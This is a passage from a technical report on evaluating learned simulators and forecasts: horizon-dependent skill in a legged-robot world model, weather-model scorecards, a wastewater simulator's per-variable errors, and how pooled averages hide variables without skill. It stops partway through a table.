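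### A robot simulator at 1 step and at 368

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) shows how much the assessment of a simulator can depend on the horizon. Singh rebuilt and tested the Robotic World Model, a neural network that predicts the next state of a four-legged robot called ANYmal D from its last 32 states and joint commands. Its developers use it to train walking controllers on predicted motion, 100 time steps at a time, which is two seconds at the robot's 50 time steps per second.

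The released data consist of 10,000 rows, or 200 seconds of simulated trotting on flat ground. The file doesn't mark where each recording starts and ends, so Singh looked for rows where every joint speed and every command was exactly zero, and found ten 20-second episodes. Each episode has room for only two non-overlapping trajectories of 32 steps of history and 368 steps of forecast, so holding out two episodes gives four independent trajectories. Five such splits, which hold out each episode once, give twenty.

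Singh couldn't establish which data the developers used to train their released model. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), a companion report, gives the released model's one-step error as 0.083 on the eight episodes used to train the rebuilt model and 0.085 on the two held out. The rebuilt model's error is 0.075 on its training episodes and 0.12 on the other two. The released model may have been trained on all ten episodes, so Singh never describes its scores as held out.

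The naive forecast is persistence, which assumes that the robot stays in its last state. Singh calls this the floor. The main error measure is the mean absolute error over 45 state variables, each divided by its standard deviation. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) lists these variables. Joint positions, speeds and torques make up 36 of them, and the body's velocity, its turning rate and the direction of gravity make up three each. Each row of Singh's results is therefore an average over 45 variables, in which the robot's forward speed has a weight of 1/45.

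The Robotic World Model learns by predicting eight steps in a row from its own output. The common alternative is teacher forcing, in which the model always sees the true previous state during training. Singh also trained models to predict just one step. The table gives each alternative's error divided by the eight-step method's error, so a value above 1 means the alternative is worse.

| Alternative | 1 step | 24 steps | 100 steps | 368 steps |
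|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 0.90 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Training on one step ahead | 0.86 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 5.4 |

Both alternatives are 10 to 14% better one step ahead but about five times worse at 368 steps. The teacher-forced model first does worse than the floor at step 29 (0.58 seconds), well short of the 100 steps for which the developers use their model. With longer training, its error at 368 steps is 1.66 times the floor's, a skill of −0.66, while the model trained on rollouts has a skill of about +0.64 (author's calculation).

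The cause is whether a model's errors grow or shrink during a rollout. Singh started pairs of rollouts from almost identical states and measured how fast they drifted apart. The gap grew in models trained on one or two steps, at rates of 0.61 and 0.44 per second respectively, and shrank in models trained on eight or more. A one-step test can't detect this because it starts every prediction from the true state. However, the released model also amplifies small differences and is still accurate, and a recurrent state-space model, one of the four network designs Singh tried, showed no reversal.

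Checking error a few steps ahead helps a lot in predicting error at long horizons. Among 57 trained models, those with lower one-step error tended to have higher error at 100 steps (a rank correlation of −0.50). In a larger pool of 97 simulators, which included compressed copies, error at eight steps had a rank correlation of +0.84 with error at 100 steps.

Singh first tested the advantage of rollout training at eight steps, the horizon the model trains on, using overlapping trajectories, and the result supported the claim. When Singh repeated the test on independent trajectories only, the result was "cannot be settled" in all eight combinations of data, trajectory length and error measure, and Singh withdrew the claim. The two methods barely differ at eight steps. Before the next runs, Singh wrote a new rule that moved the test to 368 steps, where rollout training won on all ten held-out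 episodes ($p$ = 0.002).

With four trajectories, a test that asks how often chance would give all four the same sign can't produce a two-sided $p$-value below 2/2⁴, or 1/8, however large the difference. With ten episodes the minimum is 2/2¹⁰, about 0.002. Elsewhere in the project, 3,200 overlapping trajectories came from only four independent ones. The worst 5% of the overlapping trajectories accounted for 92.6% of the total error, all of it from two short stretches of data that had been sampled repeatedly. Another withdrawn headline claim, that the released model does worse than predicting no change, held under only one of four ways of averaging the error. Singh also calculates that treating the 45 state numbers as independent overstated one result's significance by a factor of about 10¹³.

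**Pruning.** Engineers often shrink a network by setting its smallest weights to zero. Singh measured the share of the original model's advantage over the floor that the smaller copy keeps:

$$K(h) = 1 - \frac{E_{\text{copy}} - E_{\text{parent}}}{E_{\text{floor}} - E_{\text{parent}}} = \frac{E_{\text{floor}} - E_{\text{copy}}}{E_{\text{floor}} - E_{\text{parent}}}.$$

This is the copy's skill score divided by its parent's, since dividing top and bottom by $E_{\text{floor}}$ gives exactly that ratio.

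| Steps ahead | 8-bit weights | 20% of weights removed | 30% of weights removed | 30% removed, then briefly retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 97.4% | 90% | 102.3% |
| 24 | 99.3% | 95% | 83% | 100.9% |
| 100 | 97.0% | 80% | 39% | 102.2% |
| 368 | 95% | 57% | −41% | 103.9% |

A one-step test would approve the copy with 30% of its weights removed, and by 368 steps it does worse than predicting no change. A short retraining repairs it. (The values above 100% mostly reflect the extra training, which the parent didn't get.)

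The 39% at 100 steps may overstate the copy's skill. Singh's plot of the error at each step shows this copy first exceeding the floor at step 57, yet its skill score at 100 steps is still positive. The most likely explanation is that $E(h)$, which Singh defines as an error "averaged over rollouts of $h$ steps", is cumulative, so the smaller errors at early steps raise the score. The copy may have no skill at step 100 itself.

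A walking robot keeps moving, so holding its last position is a weak forecast. Over two seconds the robot travels about 1.5 metres. The model trained on rollouts misplaces it by 0.51 metres and the teacher-forced model by 0.84 metres, but assuming that the robot keeps its last measured velocity gives an error of only 0.45 metres. Against that constant-velocity forecast, the models' skills are −0.13 and −0.87 (author's calculation), so neither has skill in predicting position at the two-second horizon for which the developers use the simulator. By 7.4 seconds, only the rollout-trained model beats constant velocity.

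A timing mistake also mainly affected short horizons. The developers' evaluation code gave the model each joint command one step late, which raised the released model's error by 55% one step ahead and by 37% at 32 steps. From 100 steps on, Singh couldn't distinguish the effect from zero. An unexpectedly poor score at the shortest horizons is a good reason to check that the control inputs line up in time with the readings.

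These results come from simulated recordings of one robot using one gait, so the size of the reversal will differ elsewhere. Lower prediction error also did not reliably produce simulators in which a robot could learn to walk.

### Reading a skill curve

A variable's skill curve plots its pointwise scores against horizon, and its shape depends on the errors of both the simulator and the persistence forecast. Singh also built a conventional physics model of the robot and replayed the recorded commands through it. The model's error was 0.09 at 1 step, 0.23 at 24 and 1.04 at 100, while the persistence forecast's error was 0.16, 0.64 and 0.69. The skill scores are +0.44, +0.64 and −0.51 (author's calculation). Skill rose at first, even though the model's error was growing, because the persistence forecast's error grew faster. Then the persistence forecast's error levelled off while the model's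 kept growing, and skill fell below zero.

So a rising curve of skill against persistence can mean that the simulator is capturing something missing from the last reading, such as the effect of a planned change. But the curve can also rise for a simulator that only forecasts the average. Recomputing it against the strongest naive forecast at each horizon separates the two cases.

Raw error can fall as the horizon grows. *SmallWorlds* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested four kinds of learned simulator on simple physical scenes. The error for a spinning object went down over longer rollouts, probably because the object comes to rest and is then easy to predict. In the same tests, a model based on differential equations had relatively low errors early on, but they grew exponentially, while the errors of the other three models changed much less. The main results give the four models' errors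 over 90 steps but include no naive forecast for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much of the accuracy on the spinning object needed a simulator.

Weather forecasts more than two weeks ahead show what happens when predictability runs out. Nathaniel, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *ChaosBench*, compared forecasts up to 44 days ahead from four national weather agencies and several learned models with climatology, using 2022 as the test year. The single-run forecasts of most agencies fell behind climatology after about 15 days, and so did the learned models. The published errors at day 44 give these skill scores on RMSE (author's calculation):

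| Model | Temperature at 850 hPa | Height of the 500 hPa surface | Humidity at 700 hPa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather | −0.73 | −0.49 | −0.45 |
| GraphCast | −0.73 | −0.68 | −0.41 |
| FourCastNetV2 | −0.51 | −0.39 | – |
| ClimaX | −0.05 | −0.03 | −0.02 |

A realistic weather map for the right season but unrelated to the actual weather has an expected squared error of twice the natural variance. Its RMSE is therefore √2 times that of climatology, and its skill is 1 − √2, or about −0.41. A simulator whose skill curve settles near this value still produces plausible weather but no longer predicts the actual weather. Pangu-Weather's skill of −0.73 for temperature corresponds to a squared error of about three times the variance, so its maps were worse than a randomly chosen realistic one, presumably because it had drifted away from the real climate.

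ClimaX scores just below zero for a different reason. The other three models step forward from their own predictions, while ClimaX predicts day 44 directly. A model that minimizes squared error predicts something close to the average when the outcome is very uncertain, and the average scores zero against climatology. A curve that flattens out at zero therefore means the forecasts are no worse than climatology but add nothing to it.

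An ensemble does better than a single run because it can represent uncertainty instead of giving only one map. Nathaniel and colleagues found that ECMWF's ensemble, the best they tested, had positive CRPS skill for about 15 to 20 days.

Newer learned models have roughly caught up with ECMWF's ensemble. *VistaCast* (Hou and Wang, 2026) trained a learned ensemble on rollouts of up to 42 days and scored it on the same test year. On CRPS it consistently beat the ensembles of the American and British weather agencies and matched ECMWF's. The comparison with ECMWF probably favors VistaCast, because VistaCast predicts daily means, which are smoother and easier to predict than the values at a single moment of the day that ECMWF's forecasts give. Hou and Wang also took ECMWF's scores from ChaosBench, which uses forecasts from an older version of ECMWF's model.

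Schloer and colleagues compared weekly averages from their learned model, AIFS-SUBS, with those from a recent version of ECMWF's physics-based system. AIFS-SUBS roughly matched that system in weeks 2 to 6. In live forecasts over 29 weeks, a related version had positive skill against climatology in week 3 across most of the globe for temperature, pressure and rainfall, though not for temperature in the deep tropics. For the cloud component of the Madden–Julian Oscillation (a band of tropical storms that travels eastward over 40 to 50 days), AIFS-SUBS kept a correlation above 0.5 with the observations for 33 days, against 25 for the physics-based system. The gain was much smaller for the full index, which also includes winds. Schloer and colleagues caution that five test years contain few independent episodes of the oscillation.

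Their results also complicate the lesson from the robot. Hou and Wang found that training on rollouts longer than seven days clearly improved forecasts for weeks 3 to 6, but Schloer and colleagues found no benefit from training on more than three daily steps. Training at the horizon where the simulator will be used seems worth trying, but only a test at that horizon can show whether it helped.

Learned models built for shorter horizons still tend to fall behind at longer ones. In *Evaluation of medium range machine learning models for sub-seasonal prediction* (2026), the average of a physics-based ensemble had the highest skill in weeks 3 and 4. Some of what looks like lost predictability is systematic error. The method in *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026), which learns to correct past forecasts, doubled the modest skill of ECMWF's learned system at two to six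 weeks. Before dismissing a cell with negative skill, the evaluator should estimate the simulator's average error there on an earlier period, subtract it and score the cell again.

A climatology from the wrong years can make a model look more skillful than it is. VistaCast's reference is the climate of 1981–2010, but its test year is 2022. The world warmed in between, so a model that only reproduces the present average temperature beats that reference at any horizon. *S2S-JEPA* (2026) removes the linear trend from both forecasts and observations of temperature, so that warming doesn't count as skill. An outdated average can also inflate skill at a treatment plant whose load has grown since the start of the record, and the average of the last few weeks is then a fairer reference than the two-year average.

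## How a single averaged error hides variables and horizons without skill

A full skill table for the wastewater simulator has 50 entries, covering five variables at ten horizons, but most people who ask how good the simulator is want a single number. The usual way to get one is to average the errors over all variables and horizons. The variables and horizons with the largest errors then dominate the average, so a simulator can score well overall even if the last sensor reading would be a better forecast for some variables.

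### Pooled skill as a weighted average

Let $E^{\text{model}}_v$ and $E^{\text{naive}}_v$ be the mean squared errors of the simulator and the naive forecast for variable $v$. Pooled skill compares the two totals:

$$SS_{\text{pool}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_v E^{\text{model}}_v}{\sum_v E^{\text{naive}}_v} = \frac{\sum_v \left(E^{\text{naive}}_v - E^{\text{model}}_v\right)}{\sum_v E^{\text{naive}}_v}.$$

By the definition of skill, each difference in the numerator equals $E^{\text{naive}}_v \, SS_v$. Therefore

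$$SS_{\text{pool}} = \sum_v w_v\, SS_v, \qquad w_v = \frac{E^{\text{naive}}_v}{\sum_k E^{\text{naive}}_k}.$$

Pooled skill is a weighted average of the variables' skills, where each variable's weight is its share of the naive forecast's total error. This also holds for MAE, and the same algebra relates cumulative skill to pointwise skill.

Here is an invented simulator with three variables:

| Variable | Naive error | Model error | Skill | Weight | Contribution |
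|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.50 | +0.50 | 0.61 | +0.30 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.36 | +0.40 | 0.37 | +0.15 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.08 | −1.00 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Pooled | 1.64 | 0.94 | +0.43 | | |

The simulator's error for variable C is twice the naive forecast's, but this lowers pooled skill by only 0.02. Its error for C would have to reach 0.78, almost 20 times the naive error, before pooled skill fell to zero. Pooled skill is positive because the simulator makes less squared error in total than the naive forecast, whereas the plain mean of the three skills is −0.03 because it weights the variables equally.

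### The wastewater simulator's five variables

Simethy and colleagues report each variable's RMSE at 1,000 steps, averaged over 10,000 test windows. The table gives these errors for CCSS-RS and two simplified versions. CCSS-SR has no regime switching, and CCSS-G also replaces the heavy-tailed output with a Gaussian one.

| Variable | CCSS-RS | Share of CCSS-RS's squared error | CCSS-SR | CCSS-G |
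|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ammonium | 0.822 | 33% | 1.026 | 1.339 |
| Nitrate | 0.998 | 48% | 1.701 | 1.639 |
| Nitrous oxide | 0.143 | 1% | 0.177 | 0.102 |
| Dissolved oxygen | 0.273 | 4% | 0.347 | 0.330 |
| Suspended solids | 0.538 | 14% | 0.644 | 0.545 |

Nitrate and ammonium make up 81% of the summed squared error and nitrous oxide about 1% (author's calculation, like the other shares here). Doubling the simulator's nitrous oxide error would raise the aggregate RMSE by 1.5%. A perfect nitrous oxide forecast would lower it by 0.5%, the same gain as reducing the nitrate error by 1%.

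These shares are approximate because the published RMSEs are averages over windows. The root mean square of the five variables' RMSEs is 0.64, while the published aggregate is 0.696. One would expect the aggregate to be higher if each window's RMSE pools the five variables before the averaging over windows. The shares also describe the simulator's own error, whereas the weights in the identity depend on the naive forecast's error for each variable, which the paper doesn't report.

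The averaged error may give nitrous oxide much less weight than operators would. In the paper's ranking of aeration plans, nitrous oxide carries 29% of the weight on terms that depend on predictions, yet it is one of the two variables for which the simulator didn't beat persistence.

CCSS-G has the lowest nitrous oxide RMSE and MAE in the table, so anyone choosing a model by either metric would have picked it, even though it predicts almost no nitrous oxide at all times. The problem showed up in its negative log-likelihood, and it is also visible in a plot of a test window from late April. Nitrous oxide rises gradually from near zero in that window. CCSS-RS predicts the rise, while CCSS-G stays close to zero.

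The aggregate scores were a poor guide to the problem. Simethy and colleagues attribute CCSS-G's second place on CRPS to its near-zero forecasts of nitrous oxide. The next model's CRPS was only 0.005 higher, so even a variable with a tiny weight can decide a close ranking. The aggregate NLL did show a problem, but not which variables were responsible. If it is a plain average over the variables, nitrous oxide's NLL of 13.7 contributes only 2.7 of the 6.65 total (author's calculation), so CCSS-G's distributions must be poor for other variables too.

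### Units and scaling

The aggregate adds solids, in grams per litre, to the other four variables, in milligrams per litre, without converting them. CCSS-RS's five MAEs are 0.659, 0.842, 0.107, 0.185 and 0.465, and their plain average is 0.452, exactly the published figure. If the plant had recorded solids in milligrams too, the last number would have been 465 and the other four would hardly have counted. CCSS-G has a slightly lower MAE for solids (0.459), so it would have come first (author's calculation throughout the table, except for the first two rows):

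| Way of combining the five variables | CCSS-RS | CCSS-SR | CCSS-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE, as published | 0.696 | 1.003 | 1.066 |
| MAE, as published | 0.452 | 0.649 | 0.660 |
| MAE with solids in mg/L | 93.4 | 112.1 | 92.4 |
| Geometric mean of RMSEs, relative to CCSS-RS | 1.00 | 1.32 | 1.19 |
| Variables with the lowest RMSE | 4 | 0 | 1 |

CCSS-RS beats CCSS-SR under any set of positive weights because it has the lower error for every variable. The order of the two simplified versions, CCSS-SR and CCSS-G, is less certain. CCSS-G has a lower RMSE than CCSS-SR for four of the five variables, but it ranks last on the published aggregate because its ammonium error is much larger. Its geometric mean error is about 10% lower than that of CCSS-SR. Almost all of that advantage comes from nitrous oxide, where its low error is an artifact, and the two are nearly tied on the geometric mean of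 the other four variables.

Dividing each variable's error by the variable's standard deviation is a common remedy that removes the units but doesn't give the variables equal weight in a skill score against persistence. For a stationary variable, persistence has a scaled squared error of $2(1-r)$, where $r$ is the autocorrelation at the forecast horizon, so the variable's weight is proportional to $1-r$. A slow variable with $r = 0.98$ gets one twenty-fifth of the weight of a variable with $r = 0.5$. Persistence is hardest to beat for slow variables, so the variables most likely to have negative skill get the least weight.

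Dividing each variable's error by the naive forecast's error for that variable equalizes the weights and gives the plain mean of the skill scores. But skill has no lower limit, so one cell with a skill of −3.2, like the nearly constant solids in the first section, cancels four cells with a skill of +0.8.

### Averaging over horizons

The pooled score also weights horizons, as cumulative skill does, and short horizons get little weight because persistence has small errors there. Suppose, as before, that the autocorrelation of ammonium halves every five hours (an invented rate). Hours 1 to 3 then account for only 2.7% of persistence's squared error over a 33-hour rollout (author's calculation). If the simulator's skill in those hours fell from zero to −1, the pooled score would drop by less than 0.03. But an operator who wants warning of a spike in the next three hours depends almost entirely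 on the forecast for those hours.

The training of CCSS-RS also favors long horizons, but deliberately. Simethy and colleagues multiply the loss at step $t$ of $H$ by $0.2 + 2(t/H)^2$, so the last step counts about eleven times as much as the first. In a 1,000-step rollout, the first 100 steps get 2.4% of the total weight and the last 100 get 23% (author's calculation). This weighting suits an operator planning a shift better than one who wants warning of a spike.

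### Pooling places, seasons and regimes

Pooling can also make forecasts appear skillful when they have no skill. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine two islands where no forecast can improve on knowing each island's climate. Daily maximum temperature averages $+\alpha$ on one island and $-\alpha$ on the other, with a standard deviation of 1 on both. Each day, the forecaster draws 100 random values from each island's own climate and uses the share above zero as the probability that the island's maximum temperature will be above zero.

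These forecasts contain no information about the day's weather, so their skill should be zero. Hamill and Juras measured it with three standard scores, including the Brier skill score, which compares the mean squared error of probability forecasts with that of a reference. Pooled over both islands, the event happens on half of all days, so the usual reference is a constant 0.5. When $\alpha$ is 1, the forecast probabilities are about 0.84 on the warm island and 0.16 on the cold one. Their Brier score is 0.135 and the reference's is 0.25, which gives a skill of 0.46. When $\alpha$ is 2, the skill is 0.91 (author's calculation). The skill rises only because the islands differ more from each other.

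Seasonal variation at a treatment plant can cause the same problem. Suppose ammonium averages 6 mg/L in winter and 2 mg/L in summer, with a standard deviation of 1 mg/L around each average. A simulator that always predicts the seasonal average has an MSE of 1. The variance over the whole year is 5, so the simulator has a skill of 0.8 against the yearly average but zero against the seasonal average, which anyone can calculate from the plant's records.

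In a second experiment, the first island's forecasts are useless and the second's have a correlation of 0.9 with the observations. The event is now a temperature above 2. Hamill and Juras used the equitable threat score, the share of forecast or observed events that the forecaster got right, corrected for hits expected by chance. They varied the spread of temperatures on the second island:

| Standard deviation on the second island | First island's score | Second island's score | Pooled score |
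|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.002 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| 3 | −0.002 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

With the larger spread, more than 98% of all hits come from the second island, so the pooled score is close to that island's own score and badly misleading for the first island.

The effect is large in real forecasts too. Hamill and Juras scored forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in a day over the contiguous United States, for January and February of 1979 to 2003. The pooled score was 0.415. The score fell to about 0.28 when they sorted the grid points into six classes by how often such rain falls, scored each class and averaged the results.

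Hamill and Juras recommend computing skill separately for each group with a similar climate, and averaging the groups' scores only if a single number is needed. Giving each group its own reference removes the false skill in the first experiment but leaves the uneven weights of the second. Another option is to redefine the event relative to the local climate, such as a temperature in the top tenth for that place, although this may no longer be the event the user cares about. Hamill and Juras also suggest first scoring a purely climatological forecast to check that the result is zero. Small groups give noisy scores, though, and the seven-month test period at Avedøre may contain only a few storms.

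Simethy and colleagues split 5,000 of their test windows into harder and easier ones, and CCSS-RS had the lowest error of the three versions in both groups. They describe its lead over CCSS-SR as 42% on the harder windows and 37% on the easier ones, but the first percentage is relative to CCSS-RS's error and the second to CCSS-SR's. Relative to CCSS-RS, CCSS-SR's error is 42% higher on the harder windows (1.032 against 0.728) and 58% higher on the easier ones (0.865 against 0.546). They left persistence out of this comparison, even though its error was one of the criteria for sorting the windows. The easier windows include those where persistence does well, so the simulator's skill is most in doubt there.

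### How weather modelers weight their variables

Weather models predict far more variables than the wastewater simulator, so their developers have to think explicitly about how to weight them. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez et al., 2022) describes a learned model that predicts 227 values at each point of a global grid: five surface variables, and six atmospheric variables at each of 37 pressure levels. To get a single training loss, Lam and colleagues divided each squared error by the variance of that variable's change over six hours, multiplied it by a weight and averaged the results.

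That variance is also the mean squared error of a six-hour persistence forecast, so at the first step each scaled error equals one minus the model's skill against persistence. The scaling therefore removes the problem of units.

Temperature two metres above the ground has a weight of 1.0, and the other four surface variables (two wind components, pressure and rain) have 0.1 each. Each atmospheric variable has a total weight of 1, which the developers spread over the levels in proportion to pressure. The weights add up to 7.4, so near-surface temperature gets 13.5% of the total and each surface wind component 1.4% (author's calculation). Levels roughly 20 kilometres up and higher (50 hPa or less) together get 0.66%. Lam and colleagues tuned the surface weights to make performance similar across variables, so a low weight doesn't necessarily mean they thought a variable unimportant.

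Some recent models keep this scheme. *GraphCast-Mamba* (2026) uses the same weights, and *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (2026) also uses 1.0 for near-surface temperature and 0.1 for near-surface wind. *Otter Weather* (2026) uses 10 for near-surface temperature and 1 for other surface variables, while *Learning to Advect* (2026) gives all physical variables equal weight.

*AICON* (Göcke, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) describes the model that the German weather service has used operationally since March 2026. Its training loss gives pressure a weight of 15, temperature 1 and wind 0.1. The developers chose these weights so that each variable would contribute about equally to the loss after the first training step. Pressure probably needs a large weight because it changes little in three hours compared with its overall spread, so its scaled errors start out tiny.

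A large weight doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Over a year of forecasts, AICON predicted surface pressure less well than the service's physics-based model beyond about day 2. It predicted most surface variables better in the first few days, more clearly in summer than in winter. Göcke and colleagues report these results by variable, region, season and lead time, and call them mixed overall.

### Headline counts

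Weather modelers often summarize a scorecard by counting the cells in which their model beats a rival. Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast, on 1,380 combinations of variable, level and lead time. GraphCast was better on 90.3% of them and significantly better on 89.9%. The significant share rose to 96.9% of 1,280 combinations without the 50 hPa level, and to 99.7% of 1,180 without the 100 hPa level as well.

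These percentages imply that GraphCast had a significant win on at most one of the 100 targets at 50 hPa and on about 64 of the 100 at 100 hPa (author's calculation). A model that wins 90% of the cells can therefore fail at an entire level of the atmosphere. Lam and colleagues disclose the weakness and note that the training weights are lowest there. It matters for forecasting the stratosphere, though most users need forecasts only near the ground and can ignore it.

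Learned ensembles now beat ECMWF's ensemble on almost all forecast targets. *Sonny-ENS* (2026) reports a lower CRPS than that ensemble in 96% of 570 cells (19 variables at 30 lead times) for the test year 2022, and in all 133 of its headline targets. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) reports a share of more than 96% for Google DeepMind's GenCast, on a different list of targets and a different year. With both models at about 96%, this percentage no longer helps much in choosing between them.

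Direct comparisons are more informative, but their results depend on the year and on which cells are counted. Sonny-ENS beat the operational version of GenCast on 65% of the headline targets in 2022 and on 92% in 2020. It beat ArchesWeatherGen, another learned ensemble, on 49% of 70 headline targets but on 72% of 190 scorecard cells.

All these counts compare one model with another, so a cell can count as a win even when neither model beats climatology, which is quite possible towards the end of a two-week forecast.

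Developers can also drop a variable between training and publication. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026), in *WeatherNext 3*, trained their model to predict a solar-radiation variable, among many others, but found during development that its skill on that variable was substantially worse than expected. They don't release those forecasts or evaluate them in the paper, as a footnote explains. Withholding a bad variable is the right decision for users, but it means that every average in the paper excludes that variable.

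### Scores by country and region

A global average can also hide where a model does badly. *SAFE* (Masi and Balestriero, 2025) computed RMSE separately for 231 countries and territories, using 2020 forecasts from six learned weather models, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. For temperature at 850 hPa (about 1.5 kilometres up), the gap in RMSE between the best and worst territories was 0.47 to 0.85 °C at 12 hours, depending on the model, and 3.9 to 5.0 °C at ten days.

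They also grouped territories by income. At 12 hours, four of the six models had their largest temperature errors in low-income territories. From 48 hours on, every model's error increased with income, and by day 10 the gap between income groups was 1.6 to 2.1 °C.

Raw RMSE can't establish the bias against high-income countries that Masi and Balestriero describe. Weather varies more from day to day outside the tropics, where most rich countries lie. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026) finds systematically higher RMSE in the middle latitudes than in the tropics and attributes the difference to this variability. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) splits the error for the height of the 500 hPa surface by latitude. In the tropics, the error stays between about 10 and 22 metres and hardly grows over ten days, because the height varies little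 there.

Scoring each territory against its own climatology, as Hamill and Juras would advise, might shrink or reverse the income gap. Week 3 forecasts suggest that a reversal is possible, since Schloer and colleagues' model has negative temperature skill in the deep tropics, where raw errors are low. Skill scores can also mislead in some regions. Schloer and colleagues found some of their largest rainfall gains over ECMWF's physics-based system in very dry regions, and they caution that low normal rainfall can inflate a relative score.

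A user may care about only a very small region. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) compares GenCast with FCN3, another learned ensemble. GenCast's CRPS is about 1% lower over the whole globe but 3 to 5% lower around tropical cyclones, at horizons from one to nine days. The global score covers vast areas without a cyclone, so it is a poor measure of the forecasts that coastal authorities need.

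### Where a single number is useful

Training requires an aggregate error because the fitting procedure needs a single quantity to reduce. An aggregate also makes it easier for developers to compare dozens of candidate models. If the operator can estimate how much harm each kind of error does, a sum weighted by those estimates is better than a table of separate errors, because it measures the total harm.

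Averaging over many variables also reduces noise. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) drew random subsets from a benchmark of 190 variables and scored the same forecasting models on each. With 10 to 40 variables, the models' ranking could change substantially from one subset to another, and it stabilized only as the subsets grew. The wastewater test has five variables, so its ranking of models with similar errors probably wouldn't carry over to a different set of sensors.

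Engineers also use aggregate error to check whether a retrained simulator has become worse. This catches large faults in variables that make up much of the aggregate. In the follow-up study of the Avedøre simulator, the standard deviation of the aggregate RMSE across training runs was about 7% of its average. A fault that doubled the nitrous oxide error would raise the aggregate by only 1.5%, so the check would miss it. Catching such faults would require a separate threshold for each variable.

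Meteorologists increasingly expect more of a model than good average scores. *WP-MIP* (2026), a comparison of learned, hybrid and physics-based weather models, calls competitive standard scores "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for models with learned components. In *ClimateBench v2.0*, Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues (2026) require climate models to pass tests of physical credibility, such as energy conservation, before scoring them. They cite earlier findings that climate models' rankings vary considerably by variable.

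### Other ways to combine the cells

Several other summaries are less sensitive to units than a pooled error. The table shows them for the three-variable simulator from the start of this section (A) and for a second invented simulator (B) with a skill of 0.2 for every variable.

| Summary | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Skill by variable | +0.5, +0.4, −1.0 | +0.2, +0.2, +0.2 |
| Pooled skill | +0.43 | +0.20 |
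| Plain mean of skills | −0.03 | +0.20 |
| One minus the geometric mean of error ratios | +0.16 | +0.20 |
| Share of variables with positive skill | 67% | 100% |
| Worst variable | −1.0 | +0.2 |

A does better only on pooled skill. An operator who needs just the first variable should still choose A, but none of the summaries show this.

To compute the geometric mean of error ratios, the evaluator divides the model's error by the naive forecast's error in each cell, then takes the $n$th root of the product of the $n$ ratios. One minus that mean is a skill score, which *fev-bench* (2025) and *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), two benchmarks for time-series forecasting, both use. Units cancel in each ratio, and the choice of baseline can't change the ranking of two models, as it can with an arithmetic mean. Suppose one model has errors of 1 and 4 on two tasks and another has errors of 2 and 2. Against a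 baseline with errors of 4 and 4, their arithmetic mean ratios are 0.625 and 0.5, so the second model wins. Against a baseline with errors of 1 and 4, they are 1.0 and 1.25, so the first model wins. The two models' geometric means are equal under either baseline.

Good cells can still offset bad ones in a geometric mean, since a ratio of 0.5 exactly cancels a ratio of 2. The mean is also sensitive to cells where either error is close to zero, which is why CCSS-G's constant forecast of almost no nitrous oxide received so much credit. Both benchmarks limit each ratio to between 0.01 and 100, but a single cell can still strongly affect the score. If a simulator has a ratio of 0.8 in 19 cells and 100 in the twentieth, its overall score is −0.02 (author's calculation), so one cell where persistence is almost exactly right, such as nitrous oxide in a calm period, can cancel the skill in the other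 19.

The share of cells passing is easy to explain, and no single cell can dominate it. It ignores the size of each win or loss, so a disastrous loss counts the same as a marginal one. It also depends on which cells the evaluator chooses to test. Testing oxygen at 40 horizons and nitrous oxide at ten gives oxygen four times the weight. *fev-bench* uses a related measure, the average win rate against the other models, and notes that it changes whenever someone adds a model to the benchmark.

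Some cells will also show positive skill by luck. *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (2026) derives confidence bands for a whole array of skill scores across variables, horizons and places. The evaluator can then count a cell as skillful only if its band lies above zero.

**Worst cell.** Reporting the lowest skill score prevents a good variable from hiding a failed one. But the lowest of many noisy scores is usually below that cell's true skill. If all 50 cells have a true skill of 0.2 and each is measured independently with a standard error of 0.1, the lowest score would average about −0.02 (author's calculation), wrongly suggesting that the simulator does worse than persistence in that cell. The worst cell may also be irrelevant to the decision, like solids in the aeration question, or have negative skill but an error too small to matter. The lowest score also doesn't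 show how many cells failed.

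## When low average error misses the events that matter

Squared error favors forecasts near the middle of the range, so even for a single variable at a single horizon, a simulator can have positive skill and still never predict the peak the operator needs to know about.

### Why accurate forecasts are too flat

Suppose ammonium eight hours from now is equally likely to be 2 or 10 mg/L, and nothing in the plant's data indicates which. A forecast of 6 is always off by 4, so its mean squared error is 16. A forecast of 10 is right half the time and off by 8 the other half, so its mean squared error is 32. The forecast of 6 has half the error, but it never predicts that ammonium will exceed a limit of 8 mg/L, which happens half the time.

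The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is always the conditional average, meaning the average of the outcomes that are still possible given what is known. For such a forecast,

$$\text{Var}(x) = \text{Var}(\hat{x}) + \text{Var}(x - \hat{x}),$$

so unless the forecast is perfect, it varies less than reality. If ρ is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, the standard deviation of the forecasts is ρ times that of the outcomes.

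If a variable is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an event is any value below −1, events make up 15.9% of cases. A forecast that minimizes average error falls below −1 in only about 4.8% of cases if its correlation with the outcome is 0.6, and in about 0.6% if the correlation is 0.4. The shortfall is proportionally larger for rarer events. Values below −2 occur in 2.3% of cases, but the forecast with a correlation of 0.6 falls below −2 in only 0.04%.

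A flat forecast may still contain useful information. If the variable's autocorrelation at some horizon is 0.6, damped persistence predicts 0.6 times the last reading, so it contains exactly the same information as persistence (author's calculation):

| Forecast | Alarm when forecast is below | MSE | Events detected | Alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | −1 | 0.80 | 46% | 54% |
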